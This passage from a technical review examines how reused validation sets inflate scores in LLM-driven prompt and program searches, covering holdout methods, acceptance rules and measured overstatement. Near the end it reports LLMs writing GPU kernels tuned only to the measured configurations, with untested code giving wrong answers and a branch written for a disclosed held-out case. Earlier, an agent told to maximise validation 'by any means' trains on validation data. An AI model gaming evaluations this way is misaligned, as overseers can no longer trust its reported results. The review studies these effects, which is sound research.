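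With high probability, the score the Ladder releases stays close to the true performance of the best submission so far, whatever strategy the contestant follows. Blum and Hardt prove that for a suitable η the error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is now the number of submissions. They also prove that no method can do better than order √(log k / n), even when the submissions are fixed in advance. The Ladder's guarantee is possible because it does not cover submissions that fail to clear the margin. Earlier work had shown, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can stay accurate on many more than n² adaptively chosen queries if it has to answer every one.

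The constants are less favorable than the rates. With 50 submissions and 5,000 instances, the best choice of η gives a 95% guarantee to within about 0.19. With 32 instances, no choice of η gives a guarantee below 1.

The margin still helps in cases that the guarantee does not cover. In the route-direction example, suppose the search requires an improvement of more than 0.02. A reversal that suits three maps and harms one gains 0.0125 and fails. Only a reversal that suits all four maps in a group passes, because it gains 0.025. The margin reduces the average inflation after eight rounds from 0.038 to 0.013, but it would also exclude a real improvement of 0.01.

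Choosing η in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates the margin from the data. A new submission must beat the best one by at least one standard error of the difference between them, computed instance by instance. They call this test a heuristic because the submissions depend on the data and the test runs many times without correction. Under an adapted form of the majority-vote attack, this version's bias stayed small, while that of an ordinary leaderboard grew with every submission. Each lucky success makes the next one less likely by a constant factor. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real competition, and the Ladder's ranking hardly differed from the original.

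A more patient attacker can defeat this version when the leaderboard set is small. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) simulated 120 records with 1,000 features and shuffled the outcome so that no feature could predict it. About 40 of the records served as the leaderboard set. The attacker submits a model for each feature in turn and notes which one caused the last jump in the released score. It then adds that feature to every model and goes through the remaining features again. After ten passes, the mean squared error on the leaderboard was around 0.4. Guessing the average gives about 1, and the model could expect to do no better than that on fresh records. The attack took thousands of submissions, which is more than many program searches make but within the range of large ones. Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose releasing an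 average score over random resamples of the leaderboard data instead of the exact score, which makes it harder to see which feature caused a small gain.

An ordinary loop that keeps a new program only if it scores better resembles the Ladder, which also counts only improvements. Blum and Hardt suggest this is one reason reuse often does little harm, because analysts who only check whether a new model scores well above the previous best are in effect running their algorithm. Most program searches don't meet that condition, since they accept any improvement, however small, and also give the LLM the exact scores of failed candidates.

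### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues take a different approach that uses the training set to answer most questions. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and a holdout set, which plays the role of the validation set here. The analyst may inspect the training set freely but can reach the holdout set only through the algorithm. For each program the analyst asks about, Thresholdout does the following:

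1. It computes the program's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the training score.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

If a program does equally well on the training and holdout sets, the analyst learns only that the two scores agree. The analyst sees the holdout score only when the program has overfitted the training set, and even then with noise added. The noise keeps any single holdout record from having much influence on the answers, a property called differential privacy. This prevents the analyst from detecting the influence of individual records and writing a program that fits them.

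Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the program's true performance until the budget runs out. The required holdout size grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so n holdout records can support a number of questions exponential in n. The budget, which can be almost as large as n², limits how many of these questions can expose overfitting. On the coin-flip data, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting the holdout set and reported accuracies within 0.04 of the true values. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the attributes a weak but real correlation with the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

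Those experiments used 10,000 holdout records and settings less strict than the proof requires. For 50 questions, a tolerance of 0.1, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the proof's constants require about 1.3 million records. With a small set, chance differences also use up the budget. Suppose a routing firm has 64 training maps and 32 validation maps, with the usual standard deviation of 0.10, so that the two averages for an honest program differ by chance with a standard deviation of 0.022. At the experiments' threshold of 0.04, and before any noise is added, about one honest program in 15 would trigger a deduction.

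### Why reused benchmarks have held up

Thousands of researchers have tuned models against the same few test sets, so the standard benchmarks of machine learning would have become useless long ago if the worst case were typical. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether this had happened to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs. They built new test sets, closely following the original procedures, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet.

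The pattern of the drops does not fit adaptive reuse. If researchers had fitted their models to the old test sets, the newest models should have lost the most. They lost the least, and each point gained on an old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. A more likely cause is that the new photographs were slightly harder, which would be a distribution shift. In the terms used here, the old scores were inflated, but the improvements from one model to the next were not overstated.

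Competitions show a similar pattern. Roelofs and others (2019) compared public leaderboards with final rankings on separate data in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting, according to a summary in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026). *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which reviews 15 years of the platform's data, also finds that public and private scores generally rise together, although both vary considerably.

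This is partly because models resemble one another. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured how often each pair of 66 ImageNet models was both right or both wrong on the same photograph. The average was 85%, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. At these models' average accuracy, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors. By the earlier formula for similar candidates, this would reduce the inflation of the best score by a little over a third.

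Mania and colleagues also worked out how similarity between models affects the guarantees. For ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs, the ordinary bound guarantees that every score is within one percentage point of the truth for up to about 257,000 models fixed in advance. Accounting for similarity allows four times as many. They also show that, under adaptive reuse, the error can grow as √(√k/n) instead of √(k/n) if all the models that might arise are similar enough. However, they could measure similarity only among models that people had built, not among all those that other test results would have led people to build.

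Even if the models were not similar, 50,000 photographs would make the effect of luck among fixed models almost negligible. But researchers had gone through many rounds of feedback without getting anything like the worst case, and that still needed explaining.

### Short descriptions and one-bit feedback

Bertran and colleagues tested the idea that successful strategies are simple. A researcher may see hundreds of benchmark scores but often keeps only a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network and a learning rate. A strategy that can be specified in a few words cannot contain much information about the test set. This idea is hard to check with human researchers because they cannot forget what they have seen, whereas an LLM agent can start again with no memory.

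The experiments covered eight datasets: census records, synthetic gene-expression data, film-review sentiment, two image-classification tasks, image generation, language modelling, and a model of human preferences between chatbot answers. On each dataset, an agent called the explorer, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus, repeatedly edited a training script, trained a model and received the model's score on a validation set. Seven of the validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, and the language-modelling set had five million tokens, the word fragments that LLMs read and write. A separate test set remained hidden throughout. Validation and test scores stayed close together on all eight datasets, even though some runs lasted several hundred rounds.

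Each time the explorer reached a new best score, a second agent read its notes and compressed the strategy into a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens. A third agent, the reproducer, received this prompt and the training data. It had no access to the explorer's code or the validation set, and was told not to run any search of its own. With the 32-token limit, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. The three failures were on the image-classification tasks. With an empty prompt, the reproducer only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts carried the strategy. One language-modelling strategy, which involved about 30 non-default choices, still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but not to 8.

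These results are evidence that the strategies were simple, but the guarantee they provide is limited. A counting bound applies to the reproducer's model, because the prompt is its only link to the validation set, but not directly to the explorer's model. The bound is also loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token prompt and 5,000 validation examples give a margin of about 20 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues point out that the bound treats every string of tokens as equally likely, although the prompts use a small set of technical shorthand.

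In a second set of runs, the explorer no longer received scores and learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far, which is a one-bit variant of the Ladder with no margin. On all eight datasets, it did as well on the test set as it had with full scores, or slightly better. Bertran and colleagues conclude that the explorer was mostly choosing between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer.

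For the guarantee, they fixed a limit of 50 queries and 7 improvements before the runs began. The first model always counts as an improvement. By the time of the j-th improvement, the sequence of answers is then determined by which of the other 49 queries were the earlier improvements, so the number of possible sequences is at most

N_j = C(49, j − 1),

the number of ways to choose j − 1 queries out of 49. For the seventh improvement this is about 14 million, far fewer than the 2^50 sequences that 50 unrestricted answers would allow. Splitting the 5% risk of failure evenly over the seven improvements gives a margin of

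√(ln(2 · N_j · 7 / 0.05) / (2n)).

With 5,000 validation examples, the margin grows from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh, and all seven margins hold at once. A sharper inequality for accuracies far from 50% narrowed the margins in the five classification tasks to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The observed gaps between validation and test accuracy were 0.0 to 1.9 points. In some runs the intervals for early and late models did not overlap, which shows that the agent had made real progress.

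Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They told the explorer to maximise the validation score by any means and gave it the validation examples. For some datasets they also shrank the validation set, in one case to 200 examples, or added wrong labels that rewarded memorisation. Of 102 checkpoints, 38 had a validation result more than 10% better than the test result. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer at each of those 38 checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. The compression test therefore detected every case of overfitting, with a false-alarm rate of 9%.

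The overfitting in these runs came from using validation examples as training data. This is cruder than reusing scores, and unsurprisingly, a reproducer without the examples could not repeat it. Small validation sets were also used only in runs where the agent could read the examples, so the experiments do not show what happens when an agent sees only scores from a small validation set. That is the usual situation in a program search with hidden instances.

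### From 5,000 instances to 32

The table shows the one-bit guarantee for smaller sets, with the same limits of 50 queries and 7 improvements. The margin is in percentage points.

| Validation instances | First improvement | Fourth | Seventh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| 500 | 7.5 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| 32 | 29.7 | 49.1 | 58.7 |

With 32 instances, the guarantee is too weak to confirm any improvement that a late-stage search is likely to find, even with the sharper inequality. If the seventh improvement solves all 32, that certifies only a success rate of at least 50% on new instances. With 5,000 instances, a perfect score would certify at least 99.6%.

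These margins allow for scores that vary across the full range from 0 to 1, but scores in the routing example vary much less. If errors follow a normal distribution and quality has a standard deviation of 0.10 across maps, the same counting argument gives a margin of about 0.06 at the first improvement and 0.12 at the seventh. With margins this small, we could confirm an increase in quality from 0.60 to 0.85, but not one from 0.85 to 0.90.

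The evidence from short prompts weakens too. A prompt of 32 tokens can carry about 530 bits if there are 100,000 tokens to choose from. That is little compared with the information in 5,000 examples, so a strategy that survives compression can hardly depend on their chance features, but it is a lot for 32 instances. In the route-direction example, the worst case consisted of one arbitrary direction for each of 32 maps, a list of 32 bits that fits in an eight-character code. A reproducer given that code would repeat the inflated score exactly, and the compression test would pass a program that is no better than the one the search started from.

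Validation scores also influence the program more directly than they influenced the models in the experiments of Bertran and colleagues. In those experiments, the agent chose a training method, and thousands or millions of training examples then determined the model's details. In a program search, the LLM often writes the details itself, including numerical constants, and revises them in response to validation scores. Hundreds of lines of code also leave far more room for accidental choices than a list of training options does.

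Some of this reassurance applies to LLM-written programs. LLM rewrites resemble one another, as the ImageNet models do, and luck will seldom make a much worse program score higher than a better one. The danger is in long runs of small improvements, where luck may inflate the validation score a little more with each accepted edit.

In theory, the best of 50 equally good programs with independent errors would score about 4 points too high on the routing firm's 32 maps, or less if the programs were similar. A search that exploited every comparison as well as possible could produce a score 10 points too high. The bias with a real LLM would fall somewhere between these figures, depending on how the LLM uses its feedback, so it has to be measured.

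## Measured overstatement in keep-if-better loops

Hu and Tang measured how far validation scores rise above true performance when a real LLM writes the candidates and the search reuses its instances. Their test of the formula for merit and luck, described earlier, was part of a larger study of complete searches. The LLM in these searches rewrites an instruction instead of a program, but the loop is the same.

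### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

In most runs, the same Qwen2.5 model, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, served as both solver and proposer. The solver answered questions under the current instruction. The proposer received that instruction and four questions the solver had got wrong, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The search scored all four on the validation set and replaced the current instruction with the best one if it scored higher, a rule called greedy acceptance. Each run lasted 20 generations and used a fixed set of 16, 64 or 256 validation items.

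The runs started from one-sentence instructions such as "Classify the question." They covered three tasks. TREC involves classifying questions into 50 types by the answer they call for, Banking77 involves classifying bank customers' messages into 77 intents, and GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems. For each task, accuracy on 600 held-out items served as an estimate of true accuracy.

After exploratory runs with three random seeds, Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses and a plan, then ran a confirmatory study with eight new seeds per condition. They drew new held-out items and took the proposer's examples of failures from a separate pool, so that the size of the validation set affected only the scoring. They wrote the analysis script ten minutes after launch, when 16 of 336 runs had finished, which was a deviation from good practice. The table gives the results for greedy acceptance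 in percentage points.

| Task and model size | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 64 items | Inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

The final validation score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058). In the average Banking77 run with 16 items, the validation score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

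These figures are large, but smaller than independent errors could produce. A run scores about 80 rewritten instructions. If all 80 had a true accuracy of 50% and independent errors, the highest score on 16 items would be about 30 points too high. The actual rewrites resembled one another, and many were much too poor to win by luck.

On TREC, using the larger validation set instead of 16 items also led to better instructions, raising held-out accuracy by 10.5 points for the small model and 6.4 for the large one. On GSM8K, the larger set did not significantly increase the held-out gain. No condition there gained more than 3.1 points, so there was little improvement for a more precise evaluation to detect.

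### Harmful rewrites

In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on held-out items. On TREC, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites improved on the one-sentence start. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on their incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Stronger proposers did only slightly better.

When most proposals are harmful, those that pass a greedy comparison have usually been very lucky. Suppose a measured gain on 16 items has a standard error of 8 points, and a rewrite is truly 8 points worse than the incumbent. It passes only if luck adds more than one standard error, which happens about 16% of the time. When it passes, luck has added 1.53 standard errors on average, or about 12 points, so the average measured gain is about 4 points even though the rewrite is 8 points worse.

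A late-stage search is more prone to this problem than a new one because its incumbent is already decent. To imitate that stage, Hu and Tang restarted a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from a competent instruction it had written in an earlier run. With 16 items, validation scores rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. With 256 items, validation scores rose by 6.0 and 3.6 points, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6 and 2.0. These are averages over eight seeds, four of which Hu and Tang added after seeing the first results.

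### GEPA and MIPROv2

The simplest kind of search is a greedy loop with a single incumbent. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimiser that keeps a pool of prompts instead. It picks a parent from the prompts that do best on at least one validation item and runs it on a few training items. An LLM then reads the record of that run and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on those training items, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool. At the end, it returns the prompt with the best validation average. MIPROv2, an older optimiser, writes a fixed list of instructions and searches among them on the validation set.

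Hu and Tang ran both with five seeds per condition, using Qwen3.5-4B as the solver and Qwen3.8-27B as the proposer. GEPA had a budget of 2,250 single-item evaluations in the runs shown here.

| Optimiser and task | Validation items | Gain on validation items | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
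| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 validation items, GEPA's validation gain on TREC overstated its held-out gain by 26.5 points. But the small set did not lead to worse prompts. Scoring each prompt on fewer items leaves more of a fixed budget for search, and the 16-item runs built pools of 91 prompts on average, compared with 9 in the 256-item runs. MIPROv2, however, chose from nearly the same instructions with both set sizes, and on TREC the larger set doubled its held-out gain. Agrawal and colleagues report results on separate test sets, so the overstatement measured here does not apply to their published gains.

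The two optimisers also allow a rough comparison between choosing from a fixed list and adapting to scores. Hu and Tang applied the best-of-N formula using noise estimates from each optimiser's own records. For GEPA on TREC with 16 items, the formula predicted an overstatement of 14.1 points, about half the actual figure. Wherever GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. For MIPROv2 with 16 items, the predicted overstatement was larger than the actual one, at 9.0 against 5.5 points on TREC and 7.7 against 6.6 on Banking77. Adaptive reuse would produce this pattern, but the optimisers also differ in other ways.

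In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) independently tested GEPA and SkillOpt. SkillOpt edits a document of advice for an agent and keeps an edit only if the validation score rises. With DeepSeek V4 Flash on maths problems, both optimisers raised the validation score by 6 points. On test problems, the gain was 4.4 points for GEPA and 0.4 for SkillOpt.

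GEPA's result was the best of 3 candidates scored on 100 problems, and SkillOpt's was the best of 20 scored on 50. Giummarra and colleagues simulated choosing the best of the same number of candidates with no real advantage, by randomly flipping the signs of the score differences on individual problems. Under GEPA's conditions, the lucky gain exceeded 4.9 points in only 5% of simulations. Under SkillOpt's, the median lucky gain was 6.2 points, slightly more than SkillOpt's actual gain. Larger validation gains can also fail to carry over to test questions. With Qwen3.8-27B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, SkillOpt raised the validation score from 0.62 to 0.78, but the score on 500 test questions fell by 3.2 points.

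### How a lucky incumbent can block improvements

Suppose the routing firm's incumbent has a true quality of 0.85 but, by luck, scores 0.89 on the 32 validation maps. A new program with a true quality of 0.87 scores 0.87, and the search rejects it. Because the maps stay the same, the incumbent's score remains 0.04 too high in every later comparison. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in.

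A new program that keeps most of the incumbent's code might also keep 0.03 of the 0.04 that the incumbent gained by luck, score 0.90 and replace it. How hard the incumbent is to replace depends on how much of its error later candidates share, which a search can't measure if it records only validation scores.

Some of Hu and Tang's results fit this account. When the incumbent had itself won on the same 16 items, the changes that replaced it overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, while Hu and Tang's model for fresh items gave an overstatement of 9.7 points. In runs where they scored every candidate, the share that beat the incumbent on the validation set fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in the last ten generations. The share that beat it on held-out items fell only from 50% to 16%, which suggests that the search was rejecting real improvements.

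But most of those apparent improvements were too small to distinguish from zero. The share of candidates with a held-out gain above 1.8 points, about one standard error, fell from 32% to 2.3%, nearly as steeply as the share that won on validation. The search may have run out of real improvements.

Drawing new validation items in every generation would remove the luck carried over in the incumbent's score. Hu and Tang tried this in one setting, TREC with 64 items and three seeds. The search accepted 33 changes instead of 16, but its held-out gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. An inflated incumbent score can help when most rewrites are harmful, because it makes every rewrite harder to accept. The runs with new items also had fewer valid rewrites per generation, and no experiment varied only the incumbent's luck, so Hu and Tang make no causal claim about lock-in.

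### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If greedy acceptance lets in lucky candidates, an obvious remedy is to require more evidence before replacing the incumbent. Hu and Tang compared several ways to do this.

McNemar's test considers only the items on which exactly one of the two instructions gives the right answer. If the instructions are equally good, each of these items is a coin flip. The rule counts the candidate's wins and accepts the candidate if a fair coin, flipped once per item, would produce at least that many heads less than 5% of the time. A candidate with no losses needs five wins, because five heads in a row have a probability of 3.1% and four have a probability of 6.3%.

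Select-then-confirm splits the validation items into halves. It picks the best candidate on one half and accepts that candidate only if it also beats the incumbent on the other.

The calibrated Bayes threshold uses a pilot run in which every rewrite also has a score on many held-out items. The pilot supplies the mean μ and standard deviation s of the true effects of rewrites. If a measured gain has standard error e, and the candidates' errors are independent, the best estimate of the true gain is

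μ + s²/(s² + e²) · (measured gain − μ).

This is positive when the measured gain exceeds a threshold of −μ · e²/s². In the pilot for Banking77, rewrites after the first generation had a mean effect (μ) of −4.6 points and a standard deviation (s) of 5.1. With a standard error (e) of 7.9 points, a plausible value for 16 items, the threshold is 11 points. With 256 items, the standard error falls to 2.0 and the threshold to 0.7. The version used in the experiments also allows for error that all candidates share, and never accepts a candidate that scores below the incumbent.

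*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) turns the decision into a betting game. The test starts with a wealth of 1. For each item on which exactly one of the two instructions is right, it stakes half its current wealth on the candidate, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The test accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20 and rejects it if the items run out first. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the wealth does not grow on average and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds no matter when the evaluator stops, which is why such tests are called anytime-valid. They save evaluations when the evidence is clear. But even a candidate with no losses needs eight wins, and it will seldom get that many from a set of 16 items.

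The confirmatory study tested all of these rules except PACE. The table gives results with 16 validation items, from eight runs in each of four settings.

| Rule | Changes accepted in 32 runs | Held-out gain: TREC, 1.5B | TREC, 7B | Banking77 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 69 | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| McNemar's test | 3 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Select-then-confirm | 31 | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 |
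| Calibrated threshold | 50 | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 |

Averaged over the four settings, the calibrated threshold ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1). Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Using McNemar's test lost most of the available gain on TREC.

The stricter rules had looked better in isolated decisions. When Hu and Tang replayed single choices on fresh sets of 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points. The calibrated threshold did 0.77 points better than greedy selection, mainly because it accepted a change in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. More than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful.

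Whole runs differ from isolated decisions in ways that favour greedy acceptance. A run from a one-sentence start offers a few large improvements early on, and a rule that accepts almost nothing misses them. Later, the incumbent's lucky score may already cause greedy acceptance to reject more candidates, leaving fewer mistakes for a stricter rule to prevent. The 5% error rate of a significance test also no longer applies, because it assumes one candidate fixed in advance and fresh items. The loop tests the best of four candidates on items it has used before. The calibrated threshold depends on its pilot, and its one significant loss was on GSM8K, where the pilot was a single run.

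### Comparing the claims for PACE and SAGE

ZayxShawn reports much better results for PACE, from prompt-rewriting loops that used small Qwen2.5 models and reused 40 validation questions. ZayxShawn also checked each accepted change on 120 separate questions. In one set of experiments, the starting prompt contained a harmful sentence, and removing it raised accuracy by more than 50 points. PACE made only that change, while greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% brought no improvement on the separate questions.

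Final accuracy differed less than these error rates suggest. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance 54, but the difference was within the variation between the five seeds. When ZayxShawn planted a milder flaw, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE 14. An improvement of 50 points soon produces eight wins, but a smaller one may not produce enough wins within 40 questions. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs on TREC with 16 items, a related betting test accepted nothing, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points with the small model.

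In ZayxShawn's other experiments, no large improvement was available, and the models' answers varied randomly between attempts. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run on GSM8K, and 72% to 100% of them were useless or harmful. PACE made fewer than one change per run. The smallest model lost 4.9 points under greedy acceptance. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss in their exploratory runs on Banking77, but it did not recur in the confirmatory study.

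The random answers may account for part of this disagreement. In Hu and Tang's loops, each instruction kept one fixed validation score, so an incumbent's luck persisted. If ZayxShawn's incumbents had also kept fixed scores, 20 accepted changes on 40 questions would have meant a rise of at least 50 points, which is implausible for a model that was not improving. The incumbents probably received new scores for each comparison and lost their earlier luck, so later candidates could repeatedly win by chance. PACE limits such false acceptances one candidate at a time, but ZayxShawn does not claim that it limits them over a whole run or makes finding real improvements more likely.

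*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports higher final scores from a stricter acceptance rule. The rule combines a test like McNemar's, a penalty for each item that the incumbent solved but the candidate gets wrong, and a cap on the share of such items. When applied to SkillOpt's edits, it produced higher final scores than greedy acceptance in all 20 combinations of five benchmarks and four models, by 8.7 points on average. A version that compared results item by item without the significance test gained 6.2 of those points.

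In these experiments, edits accepted by the greedy rule made the agent fail up to 46% of the items it had been solving. The outcome may differ from Hu and Tang's because there was more such damage to prevent. However, Wang and colleagues give a single score per setting without standard errors, and they tuned their rule's three parameters on held-out data separate from the test set. They also acknowledge that their rule does not control the error rate over a whole run, because it reuses the validation items.

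### Auditing the gain with unused items

A small separate set of items can reveal the bias even if no acceptance rule removes it. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the incumbent after 19 generations on 64 items not used in selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a run with 16 validation items uses to score its candidates.

Over 151 such runs, the gain on the validation items was 10.8 points too high on average, with a root-mean-square error of 15.5 points. The audit had no average bias and a root-mean-square error of 5.7 points. That error is close to the average true gain of 6.2 points, so a single audit of this size is often too imprecise to show whether a run produced a real gain. With 128 audit items the error was 4.4 points, and Hu and Tang estimate that resolving gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. For runs that had selected on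 256 items, the validation gain had an error of 4.7 points, smaller than the 6.7 points of a 64-item audit.

They also tried a correction that needs no further evaluations. It uses the loop's own data to estimate what share of each winner's lead is due to luck, then shrinks the lead by that share. This reduced the average bias to 0.7 points, but individual estimates were still off by 10.7 points. Comparing candidates cannot reveal the error that builds up in the incumbent's score when items are reused, because that error raises or lowers all candidates' scores together.

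In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use new items to evaluate a shortlist rather than one winner. They freeze the shortlist after the search and repeatedly split the new items in two, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score the weighted mixture. In the main experiments, a candidate that scores 10 points higher gets only about 11% more weight, so the estimate is close to the shortlist's average and may differ from the winner's performance.

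Measured results can also change when nothing else has. In *Phantom Gains*, a study of models trained on their own answers, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a control in which they evaluated Qwen3-8B without this training twice on the same 200 maths problems. With one answer per problem, the model seemed to have learned to solve 6 problems and forgotten how to solve 9. The main cause was that servers process requests in batches, which can alter answers even at settings meant to be deterministic. Xu and colleagues recommend repeating such controls, because a single one can also be misleading. In a program search, scoring the starting program repeatedly would similarly expose timing noise.

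### From instructions to solver code

The main limit of Hu and Tang's study is that it measured instructions for language models, not solver code. The closest evidence involving code comes from *Feedback Over Form* (2026), which describes an evolutionary search over ways of combining small language models to write programs. Averages over five repeated runs were 5% to 7% lower than the original single-run scores, and the combination with the best average did not come from the search with the highest original score. Much of the luck in the original scores came from randomness in the models' answers, whereas a finished solver usually gives the same answer each time.

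Small samples could inflate scores less for solver code than they did for Hu and Tang's instructions. Each answer in Hu and Tang's tasks was right or wrong, so the standard error on 16 items could reach 12.5 points. The routing programs' quality varies between maps with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the standard error on 16 maps would be 2.5 points. But a long program has more room for tailoring to the sample than Hu and Tang's instructions, which were limited to 180 words each.

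## Programs shaped to the instances they were scored on

A program can follow different rules for different instances, for example by checking the number of addresses on a map and the depot's position. Its score can therefore be too high because its code is tailored to the instances it was scored on, and not only because the sample happened to suit it. The tailored part can be a single branch, a constant, or a whole strategy that works only when addresses lie evenly across the city.

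Suppose one of the routing firm's 32 validation maps has 147 addresses, and the program contains a special rule for maps with 147 addresses. If the rule raises quality on that map by 0.10 and doesn't help on other maps, it adds 0.003 to the validation score. With 3,200 maps from the same city, it would add only 0.00003, and other maps with 147 addresses would probably show that the rule doesn't generalize. More instances from the same source therefore reduce this kind of overfitting.

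Now suppose the program assumes that a van can drive directly between any two districts, which is true in a city without a river. The assumption holds on every map of that city, so testing on more of them would not reveal it. It does no harm while the firm stays in the city, but it fails under distribution shift, such as when the firm expands to a city with a river and two bridges.

### A decoding gain that vanished on fresh data

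A search for a better 5G decoder, the software that recovers data from a noisy radio signal, produced a gain that was specific to the sample used for scoring. In *Exploring the Viability of Automated Heuristic Design for 5G LDPC Decoding*, Namvar, Gallego and colleagues (2026) had an LLM rewrite one function, which revises the estimate of each bit using the other bits that share a parity check with it. Each run lasted 96 hours. A simulator scored every candidate on a fixed set of data blocks, mainly by how many blocks it decoded.

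The best candidate closely resembled two standard functions that engineers had refined over decades, and it decoded two more blocks than either of them. When Namvar and colleagues repeated the comparison on independently drawn blocks, the advantage disappeared. The new blocks came from the same simulator, so distribution shift is an unlikely explanation. A tiny change in the calculation can determine whether a borderline block is decoded, and a long search over near-copies of a standard function has many chances to find one that happens to decode two more of these blocks. The study does not establish whether the original advantage came from luck or from something more systematic in the code.

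The search did match the standard functions, and it also matched them on the new blocks. Namvar and colleagues suggest replacing the blocks periodically or adding a validation split, but they tested neither. A fixed set has the advantage of making comparisons between candidates less noisy.

### Kernels tuned to three configurations

Gallego, who showed by calculating feedback bits that scores on three configurations carry no useful guarantee, also examined the programs produced using such scores. The programs were GPU kernels, short routines that run on a graphics processor. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote them for 22 tasks, 10 from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography.

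Each search started from a working kernel and ran for 10 to 15 rounds. In each round, the LLM received the kernel's speed and correctness on three configurations and wrote a revision. A configuration fixes settings such as the problem size or the number system. The score combined the three speeds, each as a fraction of what the hardware allows, and was zero if any output was wrong. The loop kept a revision only if it raised the score. After the search, Gallego ran the final kernel on a fourth, held-out configuration. No prompt encouraged the LLMs to game the score, and the task descriptions required general code that reads its settings at run time.

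Of 65 completed searches, 53 made the kernel at least 5% faster on the measured configurations. In 37 of these (70%), the kernel was also at least 5% faster on the held-out configuration. In the other 16, it missed that threshold or gave wrong answers. Gallego classified these failures by cause, and the table gives one example of each, with speeds relative to the starting kernel.

| What happened | Cases | Example | Measured speed | Held-out speed |
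|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned the measured case, neglected others | 9 | Proof-checking step, Opus | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Wrong answers in code that never ran during the search | 2 | Table lookup proof, Gemini | 36.5× | Incorrect |
| Strategy suited only to the measured data | 3 | Sorting points into buckets, Gemini | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| Branch written for a disclosed held-out case | 4, counted as successes | Keccak hashing, Gemini | 10.4× | 15.7× |
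| No room to improve on the held-out case | 2 | Number transform, Gemini | 1.40× | 1.01× |

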